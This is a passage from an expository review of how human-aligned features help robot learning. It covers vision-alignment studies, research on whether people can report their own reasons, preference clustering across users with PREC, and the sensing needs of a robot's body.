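Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, used a different kind of judgement. People decided which of two images was more like a third, when all three showed roughly the same content but differed in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. Training on 13,900 of these comparisons had mixed effects:

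- **Counting objects:** results improved in 35 of 36 comparisons.
- **Outlining objects:** results improved in 16 of 20.
- **Estimating depth:** results improved in 27 of 36.
- **Classifying natural images:** accuracy fell in 35 of 42.

The type of human judgement mattered. When Sundaram and colleagues trained on the odd-one-out answers instead, the models generally got worse at counting and at finding the same item of clothing in other photographs. Yet AligNet improved classification using the same source of answers. Too much training also reduced the benefit. In the clothing test, performance peaked early and declined after about 1,000 steps.

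Counting, outlining and estimating depth are closer to what a robot arm needs than naming dog breeds, so these results are encouraging for robotics, although none of the experiments involved controlling a robot. Image classification also favours human categories because people define the right answer, whereas physics determines whether a robot succeeds in grasping a cup.

A representation may also score well on alignment with humans but have the wrong level of detail for a robot. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks trained to sort images into only 2 to 64 classes matched human similarity judgements better than any other network compared. A representation that separates animals from tools could do well on such a test without locating a cup's handle. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that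 larger models and longer training improved classification but reduced alignment with human perception.

### Do people know their own reasons?

People can judge similarity without explaining it, but methods such as CIVIL and FLEX ask them to say what matters. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't do this. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked about position directly, almost everyone denied it had any effect.

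In another experiment, people memorised word pairs that included "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained this choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what would plausibly cause it. Observers who had only read a description of a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

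Smith and Miller (1978) objected that some of the experiments asked participants to notice an effect they couldn't have seen, because each person experienced only one condition and only the experimenter could compare the groups. Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that people can accurately report what they are currently thinking about, and that errors arise mostly when they have to reconstruct their reasons later. Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned the stocking experiment. If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it was worse, position affected only the order of inspection, and the shoppers could truthfully say they had chosen by comparing quality.

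These criticisms are reasons to change how researchers ask teachers for information, not to stop asking. A teacher who names objects during a demonstration, as in CIVIL, is probably more reliable than one who explains the demonstration afterwards. Researchers can also check a teacher's answers against their behaviour. If a teacher says that only the cup matters, researchers can move the bowl by 10 cm and record the reach again. If the teacher's hand takes a different path, the bowl also matters to them.

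Agreement between a person and a language model about what guided the person's actions is weaker evidence than it seems. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, the model can produce the explanation that most people would find plausible. The two explanations may match because they reflect the same theory, even if neither identifies the actual cause.

Human features can include biases that the person would disown. A robot that picks stockings, for example, should presumably judge their quality and not copy the shoppers' preference for the right-hand end. In such cases, the reason a person gives for a choice may be a better target than the real one.

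### Whose features?

Even accurate reports may differ between people, as they did when participants taught a robot how to carry sharp utensils. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that the pooled judgements in their study may not represent any individual. If half of a robot's users want it to stay away from the bowl and half want it to stay close, a reward fitted to everyone's answers may treat the bowl as irrelevant, which suits neither group.

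Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC. Users label short robot motions as good or bad. An encoder first learns from everyone's motions, without the labels, by predicting how the robot's state will change. The algorithm then sorts the users into a fixed number of groups and learns one reward for each group. The probability that user $i$ belongs to group $k$ is

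$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{k'} \rho_{k'} L_{ik'}},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the assumed share of users in the group and $L_{ik}$ is the probability that the group's reward gives to all of the user's labels. Suppose there are two equally large groups and a user has labelled three motions. If one group's reward gives each label a probability of 0.8 and the other's gives 0.5, then $L$ is 0.512 for one and 0.125 for the other. The user belongs to the better-fitting group with a probability of 0.80. The algorithm assigns them to it, but lets their labels have a small influence on the other group so that small groups don't overfit.

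In simulated walking and running tasks with few, noisy labels, PREC did better on all three of the researchers' measures of user welfare than a method with one policy for everyone. It also outperformed methods that learned a separate policy for each person, because it could pool data from similar users.

In PREC, the groups share a representation and differ only in their rewards. This works if the representation contains every feature that any group cares about, which is more than any single user needs. An encoder that predicts motion may leave out a bowl that never moves, even if one group wants the robot to avoid it.

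### Different bodies and sensors

A robot may also need features that no person considers. Suppose a shelf hangs just above the counter. A person's arm passes under it easily, but the robot's elbow sticks out and hits it. Someone who guides the robot's arm will notice this and steer around the shelf. Someone who demonstrates with their bare hands has no reason to avoid the shelf, so it isn't one of their features. The policies in RECON and CIVIL receive the arm's joint angles directly, so they can still learn about the joints' limits. But CIVIL's mask would black out the shelf unless the teacher named it.

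When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, a sensor in its wrist can measure the force. A person teleoperating the arm may feel nothing and have to judge by eye, which also changes where they look. Their decisions then don't depend on contact force, although it may be the most useful signal the robot has.

Some cues are better for a robot than the ones people use. A person would look for a coffee machine directly, but if the machine is screwed to the counter, a robot can get its exact position from the counter's corner, even when the cup hides the machine from the camera. The corner becomes a spurious cue only if someone moves the machine. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on how the scene will change, not on whether people use it.

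Bobu and colleagues recognise that a robot may know more than the person. It may see a useful tool that is hidden from the person, or know a way of using it that the person doesn't. They suggest that the robot show the person labelled examples, so that each can learn from the other. The goal then becomes a shared representation that is more complete than either started with, rather than a copy of the person's.

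### Including human features without excluding the rest

Alignment was meant to leave the bowl out of the representation as well as include the person's features, because a robot that represents both the cup and the bowl can still base its movements on the bowl. If alignment only had to guarantee the person's features, the robot would be free to add force, joint limits and shelves, but it could also add the bowl.

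Here is what each rule does in a kitchen with a shelf:

| Object | Does the person use it? | Does the robot need it? | Rule: include human features | Rule: also exclude everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Yes | Yes | Stays | Stays |
| Shelf | No | Yes | Can stay | Removed, so the elbow may hit it |
| Bowl | No | No | Can stay, so the robot may follow it | Removed |

The person ignores both the shelf and the bowl, so neither rule handles both objects correctly. Bobu and colleagues' penalty on the length of the representation doesn't distinguish the shelf from the bowl either.

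A few extra features require little extra data, so engineers can add the sensor readings that the robot's body is likely to need and still have a short representation. By the earlier formula for linear policies, adding seven joint angles and six force and torque readings to the cup's six numbers raises the requirement from 67 independent samples to 210, still far fewer than raw pixels would need. The danger is in adding features that happened to accompany the right action during training.

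It would be safer to remove an object from the representation only when there is evidence that it is irrelevant to both the person and the robot. A teacher can say that the bowl doesn't matter for the task, but may not know whether the robot's elbow could hit the shelf. The robot's own trials can supply that evidence. If someone moves the bowl and the robot still succeeds while ignoring it, the bowl can be removed. If ignoring the shelf leads to collisions, the shelf has to stay, even though no person would have listed it.
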